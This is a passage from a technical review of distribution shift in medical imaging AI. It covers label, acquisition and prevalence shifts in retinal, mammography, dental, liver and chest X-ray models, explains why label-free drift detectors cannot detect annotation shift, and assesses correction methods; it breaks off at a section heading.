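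The choice of reference standard affected which model improvements the researchers could see. For mild or worse disease, higher-resolution images raised the network's AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by less than 0.01 against the majority vote. A microaneurysm fills about one pixel or less at the lower resolution and about seven at the higher one. The gains probably differ because scoring against the majority vote penalizes a network for finding microaneurysms that most graders missed.

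Krause and colleagues also credit a small set of consensus grades, equal to 0.22% of the training images, with substantially improving their model. They used these grades to choose the model's settings. But they enlarged the training set and changed the network too, so it is unclear how much the consensus grades alone helped.

Even these specialists began with different rules for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Some referred any eye with hard exudates within two optic disc diameters of the centre of vision, and others only within one. The researchers used the two-diameter rule, which covers four times the area, for the images that guided the model's settings, but settled on one diameter for the test images.

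A reference standard can also hide mistakes that people and models share. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a study of a national screening programme, retina specialists from Thailand, India and the United States set the standard. For images the specialists hadn't reviewed, the researchers accepted the grade if the model and the regional grader agreed, so both counted as correct if they had missed the same disease.

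### Different countries, different grading rules

A grade can mean different things in two countries even if every grader follows the rules. The English grade R1 covers both mild and moderate disease on the international scale, and the international cut-off for referral falls between the two. For *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, a grader trained in the English system had to record the individual lesions because the researchers couldn't work out the international grade from R1 alone.

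*One Scale, Four Texts* (Rovai and Rovai, 2026) turned published grading rules into software and ran them on eye photographs in which annotators had already marked the lesions. Every set of rules received the same lesions, so any difference in the results could not come from the images or the graders. In one public dataset, the English and international rules both gave a definite answer for 570 eyes, but their referral decisions differed for 153 of them (26.8%).

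They then trained the same type of network three times on 310 photographs, changing only the rules that produced the labels. The table gives its accuracy on photographs held back from training.

| Rules used for training | Tested on English labels | Tested on international labels | Tested on Italian labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.3% | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| International | 81.3% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
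| Italian | 85.2% | 91.3% | 92.9% |

This is purely annotation shift. On exactly the same images, the network trained on English labels loses more than 12 points under the international rules. Much of the loss comes from a difference in threshold. In these 310 photographs, every eye that needs referral under the English rules also needs it under the other two. Some other eyes rank in a different order of urgency under different rules, which no change of cut-off could fix. For example, an eye with more than 20 red spots in one quarter of the retina is more urgent than an eye with a looped vein under the English rules, but less urgent under the Italian ones.

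But the 26.8% depends on Rovai and Rovai's assumption that no retina was thickened, which a colour photograph can't confirm. When they dropped this assumption, the English rules no longer gave a definite answer for the disputed eyes, and the disagreement disappeared. The figure therefore describes labels made from photographs alone and doesn't measure how often English and foreign clinics would treat the same patient differently.

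Researchers who pool datasets often convert everything to a yes-or-no label, which makes differences in what the labels mean harder to see. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal models, does this for glaucoma. A positive label means an enlarged cup in the optic disc in one dataset, a definite or suspected diagnosis in another, and an expert's annotation in a third. According to the benchmark's documentation, the conversion doesn't remove the differences between annotation protocols.

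The causes are harder to tell apart with real graders. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, tested two commercial programs on 758 patients from one Polish screening programme, all photographed with the same model of camera. Three Polish graders labelled some of the patients, and three Indian graders labelled the rest. The first row of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

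| | Polish graders | Indian graders |
|---|---|---|
| Patients labelled referable | 8% | 26% |
| RetCAD: sensitivity, specificity | 100%, 92% | 87%, 98% |
| RetCAD: precision | 51% | 93% |
| IDx-DR: sensitivity, specificity | 100%, 69% | 99%, 69% |
| IDx-DR: precision | 22% | 53% |

IDx-DR's sensitivity and specificity are nearly the same in both groups, as they would be if the Indian graders had simply received sicker patients. RetCAD's results look more like a difference in threshold, with the Polish graders requiring stronger evidence before calling an eye referable. Both explanations may be true, but the data can't separate them because the paper doesn't report that patients were divided at random, and no patient had grades from both countries.

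For retinopathy, labels are the best-documented cause of shift, partly because researchers have studied them closely. None of these experiments changed only the camera.

### Mammograms

Radiologists rate breast density by eye in four categories, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. The top two count as "dense". Dense tissue can hide a tumour and is also a risk factor for cancer.

Breast density ratings depend heavily on the radiologist. Among 83 American radiologists who each read at least 500 screening mammograms between 2011 and 2013, the share of mammograms rated dense ranged from 6% to 85%, and adjusting for the women's age, race and body mass index hardly narrowed the range. Between two successive mammograms, 17% of women switched between dense and non-dense when different radiologists read them, compared with 10% when the same radiologist read both. The breasts presumably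 changed about as much in both groups, so most of the seven-point difference must come from changing the radiologist.

Much of this disagreement is between neighbouring categories. In *Deep Learning Models for Automated Assessment of Breast Density*, seven radiologists rated groups of 200 patients, with three radiologists per group. Their median kappa ranged from 0.28 to 0.55, depending on the category. Merging the four categories into dense and non-dense raised kappa by 0.20 on average.

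The official definition of the breast density categories has changed too. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk*, the categories originally reflected the percentage of dense tissue, but since 2013 they have reflected how likely the tissue is to hide a cancer. The review reports that more women were rated as having dense breasts as a result, although other American data show little change. Researchers still commonly use these ratings as the gold standard for their models.

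In *BreastMammo and DenseMammo*, Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026) blame the mammography machines instead. Their breast density network had an AUC of up to 0.983 in internal tests, but only 0.835 and 0.817 on two outside datasets. They then trained it on extra copies of each mammogram, adjusted to match the brightness distribution of mammograms from elsewhere. The external AUCs rose to 0.864 and 0.861, recovering less than a third of the loss.

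Radiologists' habits could account for some of the rest, but so could image differences other than brightness. The correction may also have changed how dense some breasts looked. A dense breast has more bright pixels than a fatty one, so giving one woman's mammogram the brightness distribution of another's could make a fatty breast look denser without changing its label.

AI programs that look for cancer have more reliable labels, which makes the effect of the imaging machine easier to see. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested one such program on records from a regional UK screening programme. The share of women it would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. Cancer can't have become three times as common that quickly,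 and radiologists' opinions don't affect the program's recall rate, so this is about as clear a case of acquisition shift as hospital records can provide.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Google's program. In records of 115,973 women from five British screening services, the program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. When the researchers ran it silently at 12 sites in London, it flagged 11–12% of women, compared with 4–5% for the first human reader, and they raised the cut-off after about two weeks. The failure was in the cut-off, because the program still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old records and the new screenings.

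### Biopsies and the patients who don't get one

A biopsy result doesn't depend on a radiologist's reading of the image, so it avoids many of the problems with report-derived labels. But doctors choose which patients to biopsy. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin cancer, where patients are referred for biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious. A dataset of biopsied lesions therefore doesn't represent skin lesions in general.

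Suppose 1,000 people each have one skin lesion. Of the 100 lesions that are cancers, 80 look suspicious, and of the 900 that are harmless, 300 look suspicious. A program that can only tell suspicious lesions from innocent-looking ones has an AUC of 0.73 for all 1,000 people. At a hospital that biopsies only the suspicious lesions, its AUC is 0.50, because every lesion in the dataset looks suspicious. At a hospital that also biopsies one in ten of the innocent-looking lesions, its AUC is 0.57. The AUC changes even though the patients, the program and the accuracy of the biopsies stay the same.

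Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months after the mammogram and counted every cancer found, so their data show how much a screening programme can miss this way.

| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Share the program had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 876 | 91% |
| Before the next screening | 336 | 25% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25% |
| All | 2,001 | 54% |

The program's sensitivity is 91% or 54%, depending on the length of follow-up. The cancers in the first row were found because human readers recalled the women, so the 91% partly measures the program's agreement with those readers. Without follow-up, the women in the next two rows would count as healthy, and the roughly 280 of them whom the program flagged would count as false alarms. Some of their cancers may not have been visible, or may not have existed, at the time of the mammogram. Differences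 in follow-up can therefore cause annotation shift, because a hospital that tracks patients for three years may label a mammogram "cancer" when one that tracks them for three months would label it "normal".

Biopsy results also depend on the pathologist who reads them. In *Mammographic density and inter-observer variability of pathologic evaluation of core biopsies*, two pathologists independently graded breast samples from 695 women on a five-level scale. Their weighted kappa was 0.90 for women with the least dense breasts and 0.80 for those with the densest. Both values show better agreement than radiologists usually reach on a chest X-ray. The two confidence intervals overlap, but a further analysis also found less agreement as density rose. If agreement does fall with density, the reliability of the biopsy label depends on a feature that is visible in the mammogram.

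### Teeth, livers and lymph nodes

Differences between patients can matter more than differences between images. Krois, Garcia Cantu and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis*, trained networks on dental X-rays from Berlin to outline apical lesions (areas of disease around the tip of a tooth's root). The F1 score was 54.1% on new Berlin images and 32.7% on images from Lucknow, India. Experts had labelled both sets by the same procedure, so the labels are an unlikely cause. The Lucknow images were brighter and had more contrast, but adjusting the training images to match them didn't help.

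Dental treatment did make a difference. Root-canal fillings appeared in 78% of the Berlin training images and 28% of the Lucknow ones. The F1 score was 42.7% on Lucknow images with fillings or other dental work and 25.8% on those without. Each group had only 30 images, but the pattern resembles the one seen with chest drains, in that the networks did worse on untreated patients. Networks trained entirely on Lucknow images scored 46.1% on Lucknow images, so some of the original drop arose because these images were harder.

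In liver imaging, the scanner used can indicate the diagnosis. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) studied 460 MRI examinations from three scanners, graded in four stages of scarring. The last stage, cirrhosis, made up 38% of cases on one scanner, 52% on another and 61% on the third. The study compared a neural network with a random forest, a simpler method that used 198 measurements of each liver.

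With all three scanners in the training data, the forest's AUC for cirrhosis on the smallest scanner was 0.726. When the researchers left that scanner out of training, the AUC was 0.171, far worse than guessing. They traced this to a bug that had produced an empty crop of the liver in 115 examinations. On the two training scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the forest could learn that an empty crop meant cirrhosis. On the smallest scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had it. A program that predicted cirrhosis only from empty crops would have an AUC of about 0.19 there, close to the measured 0.171. After the researchers fixed the bug, the AUC was 0.568 with the smallest scanner in the training data and 0.519 without it.

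Even after the fix, both methods did worse when the test scanner was left out of training. The researchers compared pairs of patients from the same scanner and measured how often each method gave the higher score to the patient with more scarring. Leaving out the test scanner lowered this from 0.750 to 0.646 for the network and from 0.723 to 0.561 for the forest. Differences in how common cirrhosis was can't explain the drop, because the test patients were the same both times. The scanner is the most likely cause, but leaving out the largest scanner also removed half of all examinations, and the study didn't check whether doctors had staged the patients consistently. Staging is uncertain even within one patient, since biopsies from the two lobes of a liver often differ by at least one stage.

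Pritha and colleagues repeated the comparison on microscope images of lymph nodes from four hospitals, training a simple classifier to find tumour on top of each of three existing image encoders. The hospital could be identified almost perfectly from the encoders' features, with AUCs of 0.978 to 0.999. Yet leaving a hospital out of training lowered the AUC for tumour only from 0.990 to 0.977 and from 0.985 to 0.957 for the two encoders built for tissue slides, and raised it from 0.849 to 0.877 for the general-purpose encoder. The classifiers therefore performed well across hospitals that were very easy to tell apart. The tumour labels came from outlines drawn for a single research challenge, presumably to one standard.

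## Why can monitoring miss a change in what the labels mean?

Researchers found most of the failures described so far because they had labels from both hospitals. A hospital that has just started using a model usually has only its own images and the model's scores for them. Monitoring software therefore compares recent images or scores with a reference set that represents the data on which the developers tested the model. It raises an alarm if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. This method detects many changes in the images well, but it can't detect a change in the labelling alone.

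### Three ways to detect a shift

**Comparing scores.** The cheapest method uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, the test finds the largest gap between the two sets:

D = max |F_reference(s) − F_new(s)|, over every possible s.

Suppose the gap is widest at a score of 0.2, with 60% of the reference scores and 50% of the new ones below it, so D is 0.10. With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, chance produces a gap above 0.07 only 5% of the time, so the software raises an alarm. With 100 new images, the limit is 0.14 and the same gap raises no alarm. A model that scores several classes needs a test for each, with a stricter limit to keep the extra tests from adding false alarms.

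**Comparing features.** A second method ignores the model's scores and compares the images. An image encoder produces features z for the m reference images and z′ for the n new ones. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, then measures how far apart the two sets are:

MMD² = Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(zᵢ, z′ⱼ) / (mn),

where the first two sums leave out pairs of an image with itself. The function k measures similarity. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If those averages are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.45, MMD² is 0.12. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to 0. To find out how large a value chance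 could produce, the software shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates.

The third method trains a network to classify images as reference or new, then tests it on images it hasn't seen. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the network can't do better than guessing. The networks that recognised hospitals from their X-rays also told sets of images apart.

### Which shifts the detectors find

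*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared the three methods on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. The study simulated shifts by restricting the new set to one kind of patient or image. The trained classifier did best overall. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, it always detected a shift towards lower-quality photographs, while MMD detected it 42% of the time. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The classifier was the only method that detected a change to all-female patients, but it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time.

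Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, got a different ranking. They used PadChest, ChestX-ray14 images relabelled by radiologists, American mammograms from six scanners, and retinal photographs from three public collections. Comparing scores worked best for changes in prevalence, but it detected under 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, which is no better than the test's false alarm rate of about 5%. With 250 mammography examinations in the new set, it detected only 25% of scanner changes, while MMD detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

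MMD probably did better here because of the encoders. Koch and colleagues trained theirs from scratch for each comparison, on images shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels. The shrinking doesn't explain MMD's poor result on image quality, because their classifier detected 98% of those shifts at the same size. Roschewitz and colleagues used encoders already trained without labels, including one trained only on everyday photographs. They left out the third method, the trained classifier, because it requires a new network for every batch of images, so neither study shows whether it would beat MMD with a good encoder.

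Score comparisons can miss a new scanner, because a model may give similar scores to images that look different. MMD can miss a small rise in pneumonia cases, because a few more cases barely change the overall look of a dataset. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. With 1,000 new images, the combination detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. Dombrowski and colleagues report that Kore and colleagues also found a combination most sensitive on chest X-rays, although scores alone were nearly as good.

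### Working out which shift has happened

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the cause, because the remedy for a prevalence shift can make things worse when the real problem is a scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues' method does this in two stages, the first of which is the combined detector. If it raises an alarm, the second stage goes as follows:

1. Estimate the prevalence at the new hospital from the model's scores.
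2. Resample the reference images so that they have the same prevalence.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, prevalence explains the shift.
4. If a difference remains, the images have changed as well. Compare the scores again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, both prevalence and images have changed. Otherwise, only the images have.

A simple way to estimate prevalence without labels needs only some algebra. Suppose a model catches 75% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags one in six of the other patients. If it flags 19% of patients at a new hospital, the prevalence π there must satisfy 0.75π + 0.167(1 − π) = 0.19, so π is 4%. Roschewitz and colleagues use a more elaborate method that works with the model's probabilities.

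In the version published in 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues report that the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed ones, using 500 new images (or 250 mammography examinations). These are good results for a method that needs no labels from the new hospital. But the researchers created every shift by resampling existing datasets, and they did not include annotation shift.

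Annotation shift isn't among the possible answers either. If only the labelling rule changes, the first stage finds nothing and the method reports no shift. If the hospital also buys a new scanner, the method reports covariate shift, which is true but leaves out the labelling change. The prevalence estimate doesn't reveal that change, because the 75% and the one in six come from the old hospital's labels. The 4% is therefore the share of patients that the old hospital's radiologists would have called positive, whatever the new hospital's radiologists write.

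### Why a labelling change leaves no trace

Every detector described above takes images as its input. Some also take the model's scores, but a fixed model gives the same image the same score every time, so the scores add no information from outside the images. Write T(x₁, …, xₙ) for the result of any such test. If p(x) is the same at hospitals A and B, T has the same distribution at both, and

P(alarm at A) = P(alarm at B).

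The labels don't appear in this equation, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm 5% of the time whether B's radiologists use the same rule as A's, a stricter one or the opposite one. Using a better encoder or many more images would not change this.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) states that a change in what the labels mean is impossible to detect without true labels. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this claim for models that rank shares. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test that changed only the relation between inputs and outcomes, and none of the label-free measures changed at all. This result confirms the arithmetic more than it adds evidence, because the data the software measured had not changed.

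Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, ran the same kind of test on hip X-rays graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis. One "hospital" counted grade 2 and above as positive, and the other counted grade 1 and above. A classifier trained to tell the two hospitals' images apart was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When Ianatchkova instead kept the labels and blurred the second hospital's images, the classifier was right every time, yet the diagnostic model's AUC hardly changed. A monitor based on this classifier would have raised an alarm about the harmless blurring and missed the change in what counted as positive.

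Hospitals never have identical images, so a monitor will often raise an alarm at a new hospital. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts a change in labelling as detectable if the inputs change too. But the monitor is responding to the images, and it would have raised the same alarm if the labelling had stayed the same. The alarm can still be useful when both changes have a common cause. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of hazy patches that doctors might have called bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The pandemic also brought in more patients with such patches, and an alarm about them could have led someone to check the labels. A new reporting template or head of department can change the labels without changing the images, so there may be no alarm to prompt a check.

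### When the hospital knows how many positives it reports

A hospital can easily count how often its radiologists report a finding, without matching the reports to the model's scores. The count depends on both the patients and the radiologists. The table shows four hypothetical hospitals that each X-ray 1,000 people. For simplicity, it ignores false positives.

| Hospital | Patients with a visible opacity | Share that radiologists report | Positive reports |
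|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Less disease | 180 | 100% | 180 |
| Stricter radiologists | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| More disease and stricter radiologists | 500 | 60% | 300 |

The second and third rows have the same count, although one hospital has healthier patients and the other has stricter radiologists. In the last row, the two changes cancel out and the count matches the reference hospital's. The meaning of the labels can therefore change without changing the count.

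Combining the count with the images helps only in principle, because in practice nobody can establish that the images have the same distribution as before. If they did, a fall in the count from 300 to 180 would mean that p(y|x) had changed, since the count is p(y|x) averaged over the images. But when Ianatchkova removed 80% of the healthiest hips from one hospital's data, a very large change in prevalence, the classifier could tell the two sets apart only 53% of the time.

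The number of patients the model flags isn't a reliable substitute for the number who are sick. If the model flags as many patients as before while radiologists report fewer, the radiologists may have become stricter about what they call disease. Or disease may have become less common while a new scanner raised the model's scores. That effect can be large, as in the mammography program that recalled about three times as many women after a software upgrade.

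### Why held-out tests miss it too

An internal test uses patients held out of training, but their labels come from the same radiologists, report sections and labelling software as the training labels. The test therefore measures how well the model reproduces that hospital's labelling, including its mistakes.

Repeating the split many times or using a larger test set doesn't help. Pooling several hospitals before a random split doesn't help much either, because the test set then contains the same mixture of labelling conventions as the training set. Even an external test set can share some of these conventions. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR come from different hospitals, but both have labels produced by the CheXpert labeller, so a model that has learned the labeller's mistakes from one dataset will be scored as correct when it repeats some of them on the other.

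In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) show that an internal test can be a poor guide to how a classifier performs elsewhere. They trained a DenseNet on ChestX-ray14, whose labels come from radiology reports, and tested it on images from Stanford and Hanoi that panels of radiologists had labelled. For the findings each outside dataset shared with ChestX-ray14, the average AUC fell from 0.857 on ChestX-ray14 to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. They think the rise reflects cleaner labels, although the Hanoi images were also all standing PA views of adults, which may be easier to classify. At the cut-off chosen on ChestX-ray14, the network detected 42% of edema cases in that dataset and under 1% at Stanford. The two datasets differ in both labels and images, so either could be the cause.

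### Judging a model without local labels

Several recent methods try to estimate a model's accuracy at a new hospital without labelling anything there, and many start from the model's confidence. If the model's scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the images scored 0.8 should be positive. So if it flags 300 patients with an average score of 0.8, its precision should be about 80%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) refines this by calibrating each class separately, and reports accurate estimates under various acquisition shifts.

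But calibration relates the scores to the labels at the hospital where it was done. If the new hospital's radiologists would call only 150 of those 300 patients positive, the estimated precision is still 80%, but the precision measured against their labels is 50%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) explicitly limits its aim to estimating performance under covariate shift.

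Other methods learn how accuracy responds to changes in the images. Dombrowski and colleagues describe one by Deng and Zheng that distorts the original images in many ways, records the model's accuracy on each version, and uses the pattern to predict accuracy on new images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tests PadChest classifiers on images altered to imitate another scanner or another kind of patient. For scanner changes, the predicted changes in performance correlated with the real ones at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. But the approach depends on an altered image keeping its original label, so it can't simulate a hospital that would label the image differently.

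A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's decision. Developers often show these maps to doctors in the hope that highlighting in the wrong place will reveal a mistake. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions for each of two networks. They divided the share of the highlighting that fell inside the chest by the share of the image occupied by the chest. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlighting, the result is 1.5.

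The maps for wrong flags were about as well centred on the chest as those for correct ones. Adding this measure to the model's confidence raised the AUC for detecting wrong flags by at most 0.011, and lowered it by 0.023 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. Maps that were more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more mistakes in Maryland but fewer in Hanoi, so a detector fitted in Maryland adjusted for the measure in the wrong direction when used in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think the main reason for the reversal is that the networks flagged a different mix of findings in Hanoi, but note that some of the "mistakes" in Maryland were probably real findings that the labels had missed.

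Confidence did better, though not very well. Keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's flags in Hanoi reduced the share of false flags from 57% to 42%. Both signals are useful only if their relation to correctness stays the same at the new hospital. A change in labelling doesn't affect the map or the confidence, even when it changes what counts as correct.

**Pseudo-label disagreement.** *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) proposes a way to choose the best of several models for a new hospital. The method sorts the new hospital's images by a model's score and divides them into groups. For each group, it treats every image as negative, adds labelled positives from the original hospital, and trains a small classifier to separate the two. It then treats every image in the group as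 positive and trains another classifier with labelled negatives. If the group is almost all negative, the first classifier is trained on mostly correct labels, while the second is trained mostly to separate negatives from other negatives, so their AUCs differ widely. If the group is a mixture, the AUCs are similar. A good model therefore produces groups with large AUC differences.

Larrea and colleagues used this method to rank six models for detecting pneumonia in PadChest, using labelled images from each of the three American datasets in turn. With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943 for all three datasets, meaning that one neighbouring pair of models had swapped places. Ranking the models by their AUC on each American dataset gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so the method's advantage was small except where labelled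 data were scarce. The researchers also matched the share of positives in PadChest to that in the American data, which needs labels that a real hospital wouldn't have, though they say the method doesn't require this step.

The small classifiers are both trained and scored on the original hospital's labels, so the method ranks models by how well they would reproduce that hospital's definition of pneumonia. Its success on PadChest suggests that the American and Spanish labels are similar enough to put six models in roughly the same order. Labels won't always be this similar. At Cambridge, the best model for atelectasis depended on whether the labels came from reports or images, and this method would have given each model the same score either way.

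### Testing for annotation shift itself

Ianatchkova proposes a test aimed directly at annotation shift, which requires labels from both hospitals. Researchers train one model at each hospital and test it at the other. For each test they calculate the net direction of the errors:

P(prediction above the label) − P(prediction below the label).

If hospital B labels more strictly, A's model should classify too many of B's patients as positive, and B's model should classify too few of A's patients as positive. In the earlier example, where A labelled 300 of 1,000 images positive and B labelled 180 of the same 1,000, the values would be +0.12 and −0.12. A worse scanner could make both models less accurate, but it wouldn't normally cause errors in opposite directions.

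In simulations, changing the threshold produced a clear reversal of this kind, while changing the prevalence had only small effects. The signal was weaker in the hip X-rays. The first hospital's model already had a net direction of +0.12 on its own patients. This fell to −0.02 at the second hospital, which counted more hips as positive. The second hospital's model had a net direction of +0.18 at the first. Both models moved in the expected direction, but nobody could have concluded much from these numbers without already knowing that the hospitals labelled hips differently.

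The test detects a stricter or looser threshold, but it may miss a different definition or a less careful radiologist, since neither necessarily pushes errors in one direction. It also assumes that the same disease produces comparable images at both hospitals, because in Ianatchkova's simulations, a scanner that changed how the disease itself looked produced a pattern similar to annotation shift. If the images aren't comparable, radiologists may adapt to their own scanner and label the same image differently while applying the same standard to the disease. Ianatchkova wouldn't count that as annotation shift.

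Ianatchkova first checks that assumption by training a classifier to tell the hospitals' images apart, and treats near-chance accuracy as support for the assumption. Images from real hospitals would almost always fail this check, because networks can identify the source of a chest X-ray with very few errors. Researchers would then have to remove the differences between the images without also removing signs of disease, and they have no sure way to confirm that they have done so. The test looks more promising within one hospital, where the scanners and patients may stay much the same from year to year while the reporting changes. Between hospitals, researchers would need outside evidence to settle the question, such as a set of images that radiologists from both hospitals have labelled.

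## Can training correct for these shifts?

A developer who expects a shift can adjust the model's scores, the images, the training set or the labels. Each adjustment assumes that some part of the joint distribution stays the same at the new hospital, and can make the model worse if it doesn't.

### Correcting for prevalence

If only the prevalence differs, the developer can correct the scores without retraining the model. Suppose the model gives an image a probability p of disease, and the prevalence is π at the training hospital and π′ at the new one. By Bayes' rule, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

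p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Zech and colleagues found pneumonia labels on 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. The last factor is the NIH odds divided by the Mount Sinai odds, (0.012/0.988) / (0.342/0.658) = 0.0234. A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and multiplying by this factor gives odds of 0.0234, or a corrected probability of about 0.023. The correction keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

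A network's scores often aren't true probabilities, so Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) combine this correction with recalibration in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They replace the network's raw output φ(x) with φ(x)/t + b. Dividing by t makes the scores more or less extreme, and adding b moves them all up or down to account for a change in prevalence. They fit t and b on labelled images from the original source, weighting each class by its prevalence at the new site divided by its prevalence in those images.

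Godau and colleagues tested recalibration on 30 medical imaging tasks, removing test images until one class was up to ten times as common as another. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero and cut the error rate by a quarter on average, even when the estimate was slightly wrong. Among 53 papers that used the same datasets, they found only one that mentioned recalibration.

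These trials were designed to change only prevalence, so p(x|y) stayed the same. It differed between Mount Sinai and the NIH, partly because only Mount Sinai's software counted possible pneumonia as positive. Suppose half of Mount Sinai's positives were possible cases, and this fraction was the same whatever the image looked like. Under the NIH's rule, Mount Sinai's prevalence would be 17.1%, and a score of 0.99 would mean a 0.495 probability of a positive label. Applying the formula to those numbers gives the last column below.

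| Mount Sinai score | Corrected from 34.2% to 1.2% | Correct value if half the positives were only "possible" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.046 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.055 |

The simple correction is nearly right for a score of 0.5 but almost 13 times too high for a score of 0.99. The real error would be harder to predict, because radiologists probably hedge more about faint patches than about obvious ones. Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker and more often X-rayed in bed, which changes p(x|y) even if both hospitals label images the same way.

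### Making the images match

For acquisition shift, developers usually start by resizing all images to a common resolution and matching their brightness and contrast. This is fairly safe, but it recovered less than a third of the lost AUC in the breast density study and didn't help with the dental X-rays from Lucknow.

A more ambitious method trains a network to redraw one hospital's images in the style of another's. CycleGAN, a common version, trains a second network to distinguish redrawn images from real ones, and trains the first to produce images that the second classifies as real. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) describes CycleGANs trained to turn one type of brain MRI into another. Half of the original images showed a tumour, while the share of target images with tumours was varied from 0% to 100%.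 The more tumours there were in the target images, the more a separate classifier found in the redrawn ones. When the target images had no tumours, the network learned to remove tumours from the original images, because an image with a tumour was easy to recognise as a fake.

CycleGAN must also be able to turn the redrawn image back into the original, which is supposed to prevent such changes. But the network can store the information it needs in details that nobody notices. Cohen, Luck and Honari call their example a caricature, and they don't object to using redrawn images as extra training data. A milder version could still happen with chest X-rays. If a developer redraws a ward's X-rays to look like an outpatient clinic's, the network may remove some of the fluid around the lungs, because few of the clinic's patients have any.

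**Matching features.** Developers can leave the images alone and match the features that the network extracts from them. The network learns to predict the labels at the original hospital, and at the same time to make the two hospitals' features indistinguishable. It minimises

prediction error + λ × (difference between the hospitals' features),

where λ controls how much the matching counts. The difference can be the MMD, or the success of a second network at naming the hospital.

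*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which matching two datasets exactly makes it impossible to classify both correctly. Each image is a single number. At the first hospital the numbers run from −1 to 0, and those above −½ are positive. At the second they run from 1 to 2, and those below 1½ are positive. A rule that calls everything between −½ and 1½ positive is always right at both hospitals. Adding 1 to the first hospital's numbers and subtracting 1 from the second's matches the two datasets, so that both run from 0 to 1. But the positives are now above ½ at the first hospital and below ½ at the second, so any rule that classifies a number correctly at one hospital misclassifies the same number at the other.

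Matching also fails if the hospitals have different rates of disease. If Mount Sinai and the NIH had identical distributions of features, any classifier using those features would flag the same share of patients at both. That share must be wrong for at least one hospital, and the two error rates must add up to at least the difference in disease rates, which is 34.2 − 1.2 = 33 percentage points. A program that never flagged anyone would have error rates adding up to 35.4 points, so a classifier using perfectly matched features could do little better than one that ignored the images. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from it that such methods are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

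In practice, developers match the features only partly, which should reduce the damage. Even so, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which ordinary training on the original data works better than matching. Abdelsamea and colleagues also warn that strong matching may suppress diagnostically important differences between patient groups.

### What trials of these methods found

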